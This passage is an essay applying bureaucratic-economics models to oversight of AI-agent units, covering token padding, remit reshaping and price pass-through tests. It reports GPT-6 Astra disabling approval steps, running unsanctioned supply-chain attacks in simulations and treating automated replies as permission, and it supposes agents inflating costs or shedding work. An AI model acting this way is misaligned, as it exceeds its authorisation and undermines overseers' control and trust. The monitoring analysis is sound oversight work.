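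The company can reduce this problem by adding an independent agent to the table. If that agent did the tasks with 22.5 blocks of tokens and 11.25 test minutes, B's score would drop to 0.75, exposing the shared padding. Models from different developers may still have picked up similar habits, so a few tasks done by a person, or by a plain script where one exists, are also worth including.

### Tests on human agencies

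Tests of this kind on governments have found plenty of waste but have been less successful at showing which theory of officials explains it. Duncombe, Miner and Ruggiero (1997), in *Empirical evaluation of bureaucratic models of inefficiency*, noted that most researchers either measured inefficiency or studied its causes, but rarely both. They used the measurement methods to test the bureaucratic models and found evidence for "some of the implications of these models". This supports the general idea that how an office deals with its funder affects its waste, but it is weaker support for slack-seeking, since budget-maximizers can be wasteful too.

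Hayes, Razzolini and Ross (1998), in *Bureaucratic choice and nonoptimal provision of public goods*, modelled a local official who maximizes slack, worked out what should affect its size, and tested this on municipalities in Illinois. They scored each municipality's efficiency with a distance function, which estimates how much more the municipality could have produced with the money it had. Slack, as indicated by low efficiency scores, was larger in richer communities, in communities with less education, and where municipalities competed less for residents.

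The competition result is the most useful for a company because it suggests that a second unit with the same job would help. But none of the three results distinguishes a slack-seeker from a budget-maximizer. A richer community presumably values its services more, and in Niskanen's model a budget-maximizer becomes wasteful when its services are valued highly enough. Hayes and colleagues assumed slack-seeking and found a pattern that fits it, but budget-maximizing could produce at least part of the same pattern.

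In *Are Bureaucrats Efficient?*, Hassapis (1996) considered earlier research on how bureaucrats behave largely theoretical and inconclusive, and designed a test that doesn't assume they are efficient. The test was applied to Aid to Families with Dependent Children, then a major state-run American welfare programme. Most cost equations assume that an agency chooses the cheapest mix of inputs at market prices. Hassapis estimated one that allows a state to behave as if relative prices were different, so the data can reject the assumption that it chooses the cheapest mix.

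In the five-unit example, this test would pick out A and C. It would largely miss D, which uses too much of everything but in the right proportions. Failing the test would be evidence that an agency is not a budget-maximizer whose output is limited by cost, because such an office can't afford any waste. The agency could still be a slack-seeker, a budget-maximizer with money to spare, or an office that had misjudged its prices. *Nonparametric tests of optimizing behavior in public service provision* applies a more lenient test to 546 Belgian municipal police forces. A force passes if any set of implicit prices would make its choices the cheapest ones, so an agency that passed might still waste money at the prices its funder actually pays.

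A Norwegian study found the clearest link between money and waste. In *Public sector efficiency*, Borge, Falch and Tovmo (2008) compared local governments between 2001 and 2005 by dividing an index of their output by their revenue, after adjusting for local costs. A government with 10 percentage points more revenue was, on average, 3.2 points less efficient. Either kind of self-serving office would produce this result if it had more money than useful work. Borge and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that politicians stop pressing for savings once services are good enough. Some of the link may also come from the calculation itself, because revenue is the denominator of the efficiency ratio, and overstating a government's revenue makes it look both richer and less efficient.

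Borge and colleagues avoided frontier methods because they had 17 indicators of output. With that many, nearly every government is best at something, so a frontier would have rated too many of them efficient. A company that scores its units on bug fixes, updates, response times and a dozen other things would have the same problem. The choice of output measure also affects the ranking. Hours of teaching are closer to activity than to output, and when Borge and colleagues replaced them with what pupils achieved, the new ranking of governments had a correlation of 0.80 with the old one, so quite a few governments changed position.

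### Waste that nobody wanted

If a rerun or a frontier shows that the maintenance unit could have done its work for 60 credits a task instead of 80, the company has found consumption it can remove. That is a good reason to change how the unit works, but it doesn't show that the unit was seeking slack.

Ye and Tan describe a case from late 2025 in which a team set up four agents to do research. Two of them got stuck asking each other for clarification for eleven days, until a $47,000 bill arrived. Almost all of that token use could have been avoided, and the agents gained nothing from it. Models that have no budget to protect also commonly waste tokens, though less dramatically. Ye and Tan cite an earlier method, TALE, that cut token use by 68% with a loss of less than 5% in accuracy, mainly by giving the model a token budget for its reasoning. In their own experiment, the agents had no claim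 on unused tokens, so they had nothing to gain from them.

The way a company pays an AI agent can also lead the agent to spend too much or too little on a task. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study an agent that chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend, while its client sees only the quality of the result. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that an agent paid by the token has reason to overthink simple problems and may save money by using a cheaper model than the client expects. In the arrangement they analyze, the client instead pays the agent a share of the result's value.

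They assume that quality rises with tokens and then levels off:

Quality = ceiling × (1 − e^(−rate × (tokens − start-up tokens)))

To fit this curve, they measured small open models on school competition mathematics. For a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model, accuracy levels off at 82%, and the first 177 tokens do nothing useful. At the prices they assume, client and agent together would do best with about 800 tokens per question, which gets 78% right. Another 800 tokens would raise accuracy by only 4 points and cost four times what those points are worth. Padding would look like this in practice. Extra tokens nearly always improve quality a little, so the company has to ask whether the improvement was worth its price.

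An agent that gets only a share of the value still pays for all the tokens, so it stops too early. In this example, the client has to offer about 37% of the value before the agent will use the three-billion-parameter model instead of a cheaper, weaker one. Even then, the agent uses only about 590 tokens, and accuracy is about 70%. A company that paid its maintenance unit this way should worry more about careless fixes than inflated bills.

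Sreenivas and Larson tested the theory with a simple learning algorithm that chose the model and the token budget over 2,000 rounds. The share at which it switched models was typically within 10 to 15% of the prediction. A much stronger language model, asked to make the same choices, broadly picked the right model but not the right number of tokens. These simulations used small models and test questions, and the agents had no budget to negotiate. The results suggest that a unit's spending may depend more on its contract than on any lasting preference for slack.

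If a unit quotes for an expensive model but secretly runs one at a quarter of the price, its token count will look normal even though its quote is far above its real cost. A company whose own gateway records the model used for every call would see this at once. A company that buys finished work from an outside supplier might not, so it should compare the price with the cost of rerunning the work on both models.

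A unit's quotes give some evidence about its motive. Agents that fall into loops, or that have learned to check their work excessively, tend to exceed their quotes because they didn't plan the extra work. A unit seeking spare budget would quote high from the start, because it needs the money before it can waste it. The company can also show the unit an independent agent's cheaper run and see whether its quotes for similar tasks fall. If they stay high and the unit offers no reason that an engineer finds convincing, ignorance becomes a less likely explanation.

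A high quote still doesn't rule out budget-maximizing. To rule it out, the company needs the valuations of the unit's last tasks. Those tasks should be worth about their minimum cost if the unit is seeking slack, and almost nothing if it is a budget-maximizer with money left over.

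## Testing whether a unit is changing its own remit

A unit that is reshaping its remit can pass the tests for overproduction and excess cost, because the evidence is in the work it hands to others. Dunleavy expected senior officials to keep policy work and shed the running of services, and looked for evidence of this in the structure of an office's budget. A company could examine an AI-run unit's budget in the same way, but it would also need the task register.

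### Four budgets in computing terms

Dunleavy divides an office's money into four budgets, each including the one before it. People who talk about "the budget" often switch between these meanings. In a note in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, Dunleavy accuses Niskanen of mostly meaning the money a bureau handles directly when he explains how it behaves, but usually meaning all the money it is responsible for when he explains why governments grow. The middle column of the table follows Shaw, in *Shaping Bureaucratic Reform Down-Under*, and the right-hand column is a proposal.

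| Budget | In a government office | In the maintenance unit |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Its own running costs, such as salaries and rent | Computing that the unit's own agents use |
| Bureau | Core, plus payments to people and firms outside government, such as benefits and contracts | Core, plus payments to outside suppliers, such as an agent service that charges per finished fix |
| Programme | Bureau, plus money it is responsible for but other public bodies spend | Bureau, plus credits that the unit passes to other units in the company |
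| Super-programme | Programme, plus money that other bodies spend from their own budgets under its control | Programme, plus credits that other teams spend from their own budgets because the unit tells them to |

The last row is easy to overlook. For example, the maintenance unit might announce that it will look at a bug report only after the product team has run compatibility tests. The product team pays for the tests, so the unit has shifted part of its work to that team without referring any tickets, and the unit's accounts show only a saving. Shaw leaves this category out because it mainly concerns central departments that fund local government, which matters little in New Zealand. The category could matter a good deal in a company whose agents can set conditions for the people they serve.

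Researchers usually compare the first and third rows:

Core share = core budget ÷ programme budget

### What the core share can hide

The maintenance unit starts with a core share of 100%, because its own agents do all 40 tasks. It could pay an outside contractor 60 credits each to do 30 of the tasks, and the money would still pass through its account. Or it could persuade the company to assign those tasks to another unit, and the 1,800 credits would go with them.

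| | Tasks the unit does | Core budget | Programme budget | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 100% |
| Contracts out 30 tasks | 10 | 600 | 2,400 | 25% |
| Hands 30 tasks to another unit | 10 | 600 | 600 | 100% |
| Quiet month, only 10 tasks arrive | 10 | 600 | 600 | 100% |

A manager needs to watch both figures, because the contracting shows up only in the core share and the handover only in the total. Even with both, the manager can't tell a handover from a quiet month without checking the task register to see whether the other 30 tasks exist and who did them.

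The core share can also stay the same when a unit gives up most of its work and budget. Suppose the unit had been paying an outside testing service another 1,600 credits a month, so that its programme budget was 4,000 and its core share 60%. It then hands over 30 of its 40 tasks and three-quarters of the testing contract. Its core budget falls to 600 and its programme budget to 1,000, so the share is still 60%. If it had handed over the whole testing contract, the share would have risen to 100%. Dunleavy predicted a smaller total and a higher core share for a department that turns itself into a small policy office.

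Changes in bookkeeping can move these figures too. In 1982, Australia's central agencies gave other government offices free accommodation, supplies and legal advice, but by 1992 the offices had to pay for them. Dollery and Hamburger estimate that this and similar changes shifted costs worth about a fifth of the core budget across the whole bureaucracy. The maintenance unit's core budget would rise by as much if the company began charging it 12 credits a task for test machines that used to be free. The company can avoid a false alarm by recalculating the earlier months at the new prices.

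Dollery and Hamburger couldn't make that correction because the government hadn't published the details, so they measured an office's size by its staff. For an AI-run unit, the number of finished tasks, sorted by type, is a better measure than the number of agents, because the unit can start five copies of a model for a job that needs one.

### Measuring the mix of tasks

Someone outside the unit has to do the sorting, before the unit sees the tasks, because agents that sorted their own work could relabel a dull ticket. Say that 28 of the month's 40 tasks are routine, such as library updates and small bug fixes, and 12 are design work. The company can then calculate

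Share of routine work kept = routine tasks the unit did itself ÷ all routine tasks within its remit

and the same for design. If the unit has room for only 10 tasks and takes them as they come, it should keep about 7 routine tasks and 3 design tasks, a quarter of each. Suppose it keeps 2 routine tasks and 8 design tasks instead. It has then kept 7% of the routine work and 67% of the design work. A random choice of 10 tasks would include so few routine ones only about once in 4,400 months, so the unit is almost certainly choosing by type, or by something closely related to type.

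The company shouldn't assume that the agents prefer design. In a critique of Dunleavy, *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000) interviewed 77 serving and retired senior British civil servants and found that some preferred policy work, some preferred management and others wanted a mixture. Agents whose training favoured well-specified jobs might prefer routine work, unlike Dunleavy's officials. A unit that kept all 28 routine tasks and passed on the design work would also be changing its remit.

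Dunleavy's *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* cites an early measure of task mix, the spread of US federal employees across 18 pay grades. The proportion in the bottom four grades fell from 40% in 1959 to 21% in 1978, while the proportion in the top five rose from 6.5% to 14%. Total employment grew by only about a tenth. The researchers who compiled the figures saw a massive shift towards policy-making and management, but promotions without any change in duties, or machines that replaced clerks, would have had a similar effect on the figures. In an AI-run unit, the nearest equivalent is the share of work that goes to its most expensive model. That share might rise because the unit is taking on more design work, or because somebody changed a default setting.

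The company should also count refusals and referrals by type. Suppose 168 routine tasks and 72 design tasks arrive in each half of the year. In the first half, the unit sends back 17 routine tasks and 7 design tasks, about 10% of each. In the second half, it sends back 24 routine tasks and no design tasks. Its overall refusal rate is 10% in both halves, although it now refuses 14% of routine work and accepts every design task. A task left in the queue for weeks has in effect been refused, so the count should include any task that has waited, say, twice as long as usual for its type.

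The unit's reasons for refusing tickets also need checking. If the unit marks many tickets "needs clarification", the company can give a sample of them, exactly as written, to an independent agent. If that agent finishes nine out of ten without asking anything, and an engineer accepts the fixes, the tickets were probably clear enough. The engineer's check matters because an agent that guesses when it should ask will also finish most of its tickets.

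### Who changed the rules

A unit can change its remit without refusing any tickets if it can change the rules that decide where they go. Marsh and colleagues list five strategies that Dunleavy expected officials to use: reorganising the office, changing how it works internally, redefining its relations with outside partners, encouraging competition with other bureaus, and hiving off or contracting out troublesome low-level work. Only the last would appear directly in the handoff log. Signs of the others are more likely to appear in the unit's written instructions, routing rules and permissions, so the company should keep a dated copy of every version and record who proposed and who approved each change. It should also copy any notes that the agents write for their own later use, because a line such as "library updates go to the platform team" works as a rule even if nobody approved it.

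A rule that sounds neutral can affect some kinds of work more than others. Suppose the unit proposes that every ticket must come with a script that reproduces the fault. Before agreeing, the company can apply the rule to last month's tickets and count how many of each kind the unit would have sent back. If the unit would have sent back 18 of the 28 routine tickets and none of the 12 design tickets, the rule would shift its remit towards design work, whether or not anyone intended that.

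An agent can change permissions without first proposing the change. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, switched on every available action, switched off the approval step for each one, and then scheduled an automation. Such behaviour seems to be rare, since this was one of 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 flags for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But if a company's log showed only the current settings, nobody could tell that an agent had chosen them.

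### Two departments in New Zealand

Shaw tested Dunleavy's predictions on two large New Zealand departments that went through the same reform between 1997 and 1999, using their annual reports and 22 interviews with ministers and senior officials. The coalition government that took office after the 1996 election wanted to reduce long-term unemployment, and its founding agreement called for a single service to handle both benefits and job placement. The Department of Social Welfare paid the benefits and the Department of Labour ran the employment service, so each stood to lose a large delivery operation.

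The welfare department wanted to give up its benefit service. Its senior managers openly wanted to get rid of operational work, and by 1992 the department had put each of its services into a self-contained business unit, which made them easier to detach later. The department pressed for the merger and advised ministers to extend a new work-for-benefits scheme from about 83,000 people to about 354,000, which strengthened the case for merging. In October 1998, the benefit service moved to a new department, taking nearly half of the welfare department's staff. A year later, child protection moved to another new department, and what remained became a small policy ministry.

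The welfare department employed 5,980 people in June 1997, nearly 18% of all the country's public servants. By late 1999, the ministry employed fewer than 200. Benefit payments made up nearly 95% of the old department's bureau budget, and without them the core budget was almost the whole budget. This is very close to what Dunleavy predicted.

The labour department fought the reform. Its senior officials opposed giving up any services because they believed their policy advice would suffer if they lost touch with the people who ran them. The government took the employment service, along with 1,294 of the department's 2,196 staff. The department kept its work on immigration, employment relations and workplace safety, and only 52 of its remaining 843 staff worked in the policy unit. It also continued to buy services from other organisations, so its core budget shrank by more than its programme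 budget, and its core share fell from a third to just under a quarter.

The labour department's work was contracted out because the department had lost an argument with ministers, but the core share alone makes this look like the department's own choice. If the maintenance unit's core share dropped to 25%, the company would have to find out whether the unit, another team or the company's own managers had proposed the change. Creating separate business units is no clearer a sign of reshaping, because the labour department set some up in the early 1990s and then tried to keep them.

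Knowing who proposed a change doesn't settle the question either. Welfare officials conceded that they probably couldn't have got what they wanted without the coalition agreement's commitment to the government's employment strategy. Ministers overruled both departments on the legal form of the merged agency. In 2001, a new government announced it would merge the policy ministry with the department that paid benefits, apparently without asking officials. Shaw adds that officials may shed services to improve performance or because they lack the expertise, so the result Dunleavy predicts can have other causes.

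The interviews by Marsh and colleagues also suggest that Dunleavy gave politicians too small a role. From 1988, the British government moved many operations out of its departments and into semi-independent agencies. None of the officials interviewed thought that the civil service had started this. Nor did any of them think that permanent secretaries, who head the departments, had gained a larger policy role, while over 80% thought that their management role had grown. One permanent secretary went from spending about half his time on policy to less than 30%. (Most of the interviewees had retired, and they may have misremembered or flattered themselves.)

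The company can measure how much effort an AI-run unit saves by handing tasks to a contractor. Suppose the agents hand over 30 tasks and then spend most of their tokens checking the contractor's fixes. They have gained little time for the work they supposedly prefer, so a deliberate attempt to reshape their remit is a less convincing explanation for the handover.

### Ten years of Australian bureaus

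Dollery and Hamburger tested both Niskanen's and Dunleavy's theories on the Australian federal bureaucracy. They compared almost every office that depended on the federal budget in 1982–83 with those that did in 1991–92. Niskanen's theory predicted that most offices would grow, while Dunleavy's predicted more small policy offices, separate from service delivery, and growth mainly in offices that spent most of their money on their own operations.

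The number of bureaus rose by only 21, from 142 to 163, but 46 closed and 67 opened. Only 15 of the 67 new bureaus clearly fitted Dunleavy's pattern, in which a policy or delivery office separates from a body that used to do both. Another 23 had mostly new functions, 17 were internal government services turned into businesses that charged for their work, and 12 came from other rearrangements. The number of delivery bureaus barely changed, although Dunleavy expected some of the greatest change there. Tax and regulatory bureaus increased most, from 15 to 27.

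Staff numbers fell from 248,138 to 230,030, though about 13,400 of that drop came from the government moving three corporations out of the budget. The Australian economy grew by around 30% over the same period, so the bureaucracy as a whole was not expanding in the way Niskanen's theory suggests. But the bureaus that survived the whole decade did tend to grow. Excluding the ten largest and ten smallest, their average staff rose from 317 to 371.

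Dollery and Hamburger then compared each bureau's core share with its change in staff. Dunleavy's theory implies that staff should grow more where the core share is higher. They also considered the opposite possibility, that officials can more easily hide extra spending on themselves when the core budget is a small part of a large total. They found no correlation in either direction.

They concluded that neither theory explained the main trends, and that the wishes of the Labor governments of the time fitted the figures better. For example, staff in social services rose from about 43,000 to about 58,000, while defence shrank. Dollery and Hamburger (1996) argue in the later journal version, *Modeling Bureaucracy*, that officials may have less influence over the size and structure of their bureaus than either theory assumes.

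These results are weak evidence about reshaping inside a bureau, because staff counts don't show what the staff did. An office of 300 people could have dropped its routine work and taken up policy without changing the figures. A task register would reveal this in an AI-run unit. The Australian results are more useful as a starting expectation. Fewer than a quarter of the new bureaus fitted Dunleavy's pattern, and ministers may have wanted some of those. A company that notices work moving from one unit to another should probably first ask whether its own managers moved it.

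It should also check that the work has moved. To decide what counted as a separate bureau, Dollery and Hamburger looked for such things as its own legislation, its own line in the budget and a head who dealt directly with the minister. A company has a similar problem if the "other unit" that takes the 30 tasks is the same agents, with the same instructions, under a different account.

### When passing on work saves money

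A well-run unit passes on work that someone else can do better or more cheaply. To tell this apart from reshaping, the company has to look at its own total costs as well as the unit's account. Suppose the maintenance unit keeps 10 tasks at 60 credits each and passes on 30. Its core budget is 600 credits wherever those 30 go. If another unit does them for 40 credits each, the company pays 600 + 1,200 = 1,800 credits, compared with 2,400 if the maintenance unit had kept all 40 tasks. If they go back to human staff, at the equivalent of 150 credits each, the company pays 600 + 4,500 = 5,100.

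The company should include the cost of explaining, checking and sometimes redoing the work. Dunleavy notes in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* that British councils regularly allowed 15 to 25% for administration when they did work for other bodies, such as police or water authorities. If such costs added 20% to a contractor's price of 50 credits, the task would cost 60, and passing it on would save nothing.

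The company learns most from tasks where the cheapest choice differs from the one the unit seems to prefer. For example, the maintenance unit may know some code well enough to fix routine tickets in it for 30 credits, when any other unit would need 70. Another unit may be cheaper for some design tasks. If the maintenance unit is delegating to save money, it should keep those routine tickets and pass on those design tasks. If it passes on every routine ticket regardless of cost, it is probably choosing by type of task. To learn both units' costs, the company has to give some tasks to both, much as it reruns tasks to estimate their minimum cost.

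The unit may also pass on tickets because it can't complete them. To check, the company can return a random sample of referred tickets and instruct the unit to finish them. If the unit finishes them at the usual cost, inability wasn't the reason for the referrals. The unit may still have honestly believed it couldn't do the work, although the models that Lin and colleagues tested tended to make the opposite mistake and kept rating hopeless tasks as feasible.

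Workload is another innocent explanation for a change in a unit's mix of tasks. At the height of Britain's public housing boom in 1966–67, local councils' own architects designed only half of the new homes, and private architects and building contractors designed the rest. By 1973, the programme was half the size and the councils' architects designed 75%. In Birmingham, they had spent the late 1960s mostly drafting and supervising contracts, but by the mid-1970s they were again designing most of the city's council housing. Dunleavy, who gives these figures in *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State*, explains that such shifts happen wherever staffing doesn't keep up with demand. In the busy years, the architects did less of the design work that they presumably liked best.

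The company should therefore compare the unit's referral rate with its backlog. A unit that refers routine tickets only when its queue is long is probably managing its load. If it refers just as many in a quiet month, the company needs another explanation.

### Doing work that the company has forbidden

The best-known recent cases of AI agents departing from their remit involve *overreach*, in which an agent does something it had no permission to do. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, completing one in 29.2% of runs according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI then shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which in the company's words "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, as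 Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports. (The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and OpenAI says its own evaluations found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall.)

Reshaping means getting rid of unwanted work inside the remit. A unit can also overreach, which means taking on forbidden work outside it. A maintenance unit might, for example, rewrite another team's code or give itself access to customer data. The tests for reshaping would miss this if the unit still finished all 40 of its assigned tasks, with a core share of 100% and a normal refusal rate. The company would have to search the gateway's logs for calls to systems that the task didn't involve, including calls that the gateway blocked. It would also have to act sooner than it would for reshaping,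 which appears as a pattern over months, because one forbidden action can do serious harm.

A change that reduces one problem may worsen the other. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the shelved model showed less "laziness" on difficult tasks, but OpenAI had to choose between making a model more persistent and keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised behaviour. If other models have the same trade-off, an update could make the maintenance unit send back fewer dull tickets but break more rules. A manager who saw only the falling refusal rate would think the unit had become more reliable.

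Ambiguous approvals can hide either problem. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before it attacked and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as approval, including when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If the maintenance unit asked to stop handling library updates and got the same reply, it might record the change as approved. The company's log should include the exact wording of each approval and who gave it.

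## Using changes in price and funding to separate the behaviours

A company that pays its maintenance unit 80 credits a task can't tell from the price alone whether the unit is honest and its tasks need 80 credits, or is slack-seeking and its tasks need only 60. It would have to estimate the minimum cost of a task. But if computing gets cheaper by a twelfth, an honest unit's price should also fall by a twelfth, whatever it was before, while a slack-seeking unit's price falls by less in the running example. The company can compare the percentage fall in the unit's price with the percentage fall in the price of computing without knowing what a task needs. Factors that stay the same in the meantime, such as the age of the code or the strictness of the reviewers, don't affect the comparison.

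Wyckoff calls this a "back door" approach. Officials may hide what they want, so the economist works out how each kind of official would respond when costs or funding change, then looks for that response. Niskanen suggested something similar in 1968. He thought the best test of his theory was to compare a bureau with a private firm that makes the same product. If the bureau is the only producer, like the Department of Defense, he suggested comparing it with itself at different times.

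### When a task gets cheaper

*Pass-through* is the share of a change in true cost that appears in the price the company pays per task:

Pass-through = change in price per task ÷ change in true cost per task

Suppose the true cost of a task falls from 60 credits to 55. The honest unit works until the next task is worth only 55, so it does 45 tasks and charges 55 each. The budget-maximizer goes on until the average value of its tasks has fallen to their cost:

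100 − Q/2 = 55, so Q = 90

Both units charge 55 credits a task. They have cut their price by 5 credits after a 5-credit fall in cost, so their pass-through is 100%.

The slack-seeker also does 45 tasks, but it charges what they are worth on average:

100 − 45/2 = 77.5

The unit's price has fallen by 2.5 credits from 80, so the pass-through is 50%. The cost of a task affects this price only indirectly. A lower cost makes five more tasks worth doing, and these are the least valuable on the list, so they lower the average value slightly.

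| Unit | Tasks | Price per task | Total charge | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 40 → 45 | 60 → 55 | 2,400 → 2,475 | 100% |
| Budget-maximizing | 80 → 90 | 60 → 55 | 4,800 → 4,950 | 100% |
| Slack-seeking | 40 → 45 | 80 → 77.5 | 3,200 → 3,488 | 50% |
| Seeking both | 60 → 63 | 70 → 68.3 | 4,200 → 4,328 | 33% |
| Budget-maximizing, cost falls from 40 to 35 | 100 → 100 | 50 → 50 | 5,000 → 5,000 | 0% |

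A company that doesn't know the true cost can't calculate the last column, but it can compare each unit's percentage price cut with the 8.3% fall in the price of computing. The honest unit and the budget-maximizer cut their prices by 8.3%, and the slack-seeker cuts its price by 3.1%.

Growth in output is less useful, because the honest unit, the budget-maximizer and the slack-seeker all grow by an eighth when costs fall. Niskanen predicted that a bureau with constant unit costs would then grow at twice the rate of a competitive industry. The budget-maximizer does add ten tasks while the honest unit adds five, but it started with twice as many, so their growth rates are the same. To tell the two apart, the company still has to estimate what the last tasks are worth.

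The unit that seeks both slack and budget, and values a credit of slack twice as much as a credit of budget, has a lower pass-through than the pure slack-seeker. An overseer therefore can't treat pass-through as a scale from slack-seeking at 50% to budget-maximizing at 100%. In this example, a pass-through well below 100% shows that the unit has slack, but not that slack is what it wants.

The 50% pass-through also depends on the value of tasks falling in a straight line, which makes the slack-seeker's price 50 credits plus half the true cost. If values instead fell steeply at first and then levelled off, the average value of any batch might be twice the value of its last task. The slack-seeker stops when the last task is worth only its cost, so it would charge twice the cost, or 120 credits at first and 110 after the fall. Its pass-through would be 200%, but its price would fall by a twelfth,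 just as an honest unit's would, so comparing percentage changes in price couldn't tell the two apart. If the company's only worthwhile tasks were 40 worth 80 credits each, the slack-seeker would charge 80 whatever the cost, for a pass-through of zero. Before running the test, the company should therefore sketch how quickly the value of its own tasks falls and work out what a slack-seeker would do.

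Budget-maximizers stop passing on savings once costs are low enough. When the true cost falls below 50 credits a task, the unit still delivers 100 tasks for 5,000 credits, so its pass-through is zero and every further saving becomes slack. Niskanen expected new bureaus and those with rising costs to watch their costs closely, while older bureaus and those with fast-growing demand "couldn't care less". An older maintenance unit, or one with fast-growing demand, would gain nothing by moving to a cheaper model, so it might never suggest one.

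A large fall in cost can make a budget-maximizer and a slack-seeker look the same. If the cost drops from 60 to 40 in one step, the budget-maximizer's price falls from 60 to 50 and the slack-seeker's from 80 to 70, so both have a pass-through of 50%. Small steps avoid this problem, but their effects are hard to measure. If charges typically vary by 40 credits from one task to the next, the company would need nearly 2,000 tasks before the change and as many after it to tell a fall of 5 credits from a fall of 2.5. If the cost fell from 60 to 30, about 55 tasks before and 55 after would be enough to tell an honest unit from a slack-seeker. The company can also ask the unit to quote for the same 20 tickets before and after the change, so that differences in ticket difficulty don't affect the comparison.

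A budget-maximizer's total budget never falls when its costs fall. While cost still limits its output, that output grows by a larger percentage than its price falls, which is called elastic demand. An honest unit's budget can rise or fall. For example, if its cost per task falls from 40 credits to 35 and its output rises from 60 tasks to 65, its budget drops from 2,400 credits to 2,275. Economists have looked for a related pattern in government.

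McGuire's 1981 survey did not support this prediction. He also tested a second one, about how an agency's demand for staff should respond to pay, and existing studies didn't support that either. A finding of elastic demand would have been less informative, because an honest office can show elastic demand too.

### Falling token prices as a ready-made test

The cost of an AI-run unit's main input has repeatedly dropped sharply, which seldom happens to a company with human staff. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed level of performance fell on six standard tests. It fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and 40-fold a year for matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions. GPT-4 scored 33% on those questions in March 2023, at $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53% at 12 cents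 per million.

These falls took place between April 2023 and March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. More recent figures show much smaller falls, partly because they measure something different. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses a price index for text and code models across the whole range of quality, whereas Epoch AI followed the cheapest model at each level. Zhu estimates that the quality-adjusted price per token fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with an error range of 10% to 59%. The price did not fall during the last six months of that period.

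The price test also depends on the kind of model a unit uses. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that the prices of flagship, mid-range and economy models had followed sharply different paths. If the kind that a unit uses hasn't become cheaper, the unit hasn't been tested, and its steady prices prove nothing about its behaviour.

Zhu also found that the price of any particular model changes by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the improvement comes from new models that do more for a similar price, and two months, February and September 2025, account for half of the total change. A big fall in the cost of computing will therefore usually reach the maintenance unit when it switches models. The new model may need more or fewer tokens for the same ticket and may do the work better or worse, so the price is not the only thing that has changed.

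Cheaper tokens don't always mean cheaper tasks, because

Cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

If tokens get 40% cheaper and the new model uses two-thirds more of them, a task costs the same as before. An honest unit would not change its price, but a manager who knew only that token prices had fallen would suspect it of keeping the savings.

Researchers haven't settled how fast the cost of a completed task is falling. Zhu's data "do not establish a quality-adjusted decline" per task, but they don't rule one out. Zhu used token counts that the firm Artificial Analysis took once, in July or August 2026, and applied them to all the earlier months. Emberson and Roodman, whom Zhu cites, estimate that the cost of completing a task has fallen about thirteen-fold a year since 2023. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models on their cost frontier, too few to test that estimate. *The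 Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of getting a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. These rates vary too much for an industry average to show how the cost of library updates changed.

Providers also charge different rates for different tokens. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down what coding agents spent at the list prices of the model Kimi K3. With the model set to think briefly, about 90% of the tokens were text it had read earlier in the job, which is cheap to reread, and those tokens made up 27% of the spending. The model's own output was less than 4% of the tokens but 54% of the spending. For a 60-credit task with this breakdown, halving the price of rereading would lower the cost to about 52 credits, while halving the price of output would lower it to about 44.

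In the same study, agents given only the users' original report of one software problem solved it 47% of the time with brief thinking and 99% of the time with more. If a company rewrote its ticket template or changed the default thinking effort in the month that prices fell, it would have trouble separating the effects of that change from the effects of the lower prices.

The company needs its own measure of how far the true cost has fallen. It can have an independent agent do the same fixed sample of old tasks before and after the price change. It can also create its own price change, which nobody seems to have tried on an AI-run unit. If one credit has always bought 10,000 tokens, the company can let it buy about 10,900 for a few months, while keeping the model and the kinds of ticket the same. A task that needs 600,000 tokens then costs 55 credits instead of 60.

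Under this discount, the honest unit should keep using 600,000 tokens a task. A slack-seeker that hides its surplus in needless work would increase its use from 800,000 to about 845,000, because its charge has fallen by less than the price of tokens. But an honest unit might also use more tokens now that they are cheaper, so an engineer would have to check whether the extra tokens produced better fixes.

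### When the budget grows

The price a unit charges can also change when its costs haven't. Suppose the company's product does well and every task becomes worth 10 credits more, while a task still costs 60. The budget-maximizer does 100 tasks instead of 80 and still charges 60 credits each. The slack-seeker does 50 tasks and charges 85 each, so its slack rises from 25% of its budget to 29%. For the unit that seeks both, slack rises from 14% to 20%. The company should be suspicious if the price of a routine fix goes up in good years and nobody can identify a change in the work.

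Economists have disagreed about what happens to a bureau in the long run as it grows. Wyckoff summarises a 1984 note by Cullis and Jones, who assumed that bureaus maximize their budgets. Such a bureau has slack only while its costs are low relative to what its sponsor would pay. But public services tend to become relatively more expensive because productivity grows more slowly in government than in the rest of the economy, an effect called Baumol's disease. In the running example, if the cost per task rose from 40 credits to 60, a budget-maximizer's slack would fall from 1,000 to zero. Cullis and Jones therefore predicted that modern bureaus would waste very little.

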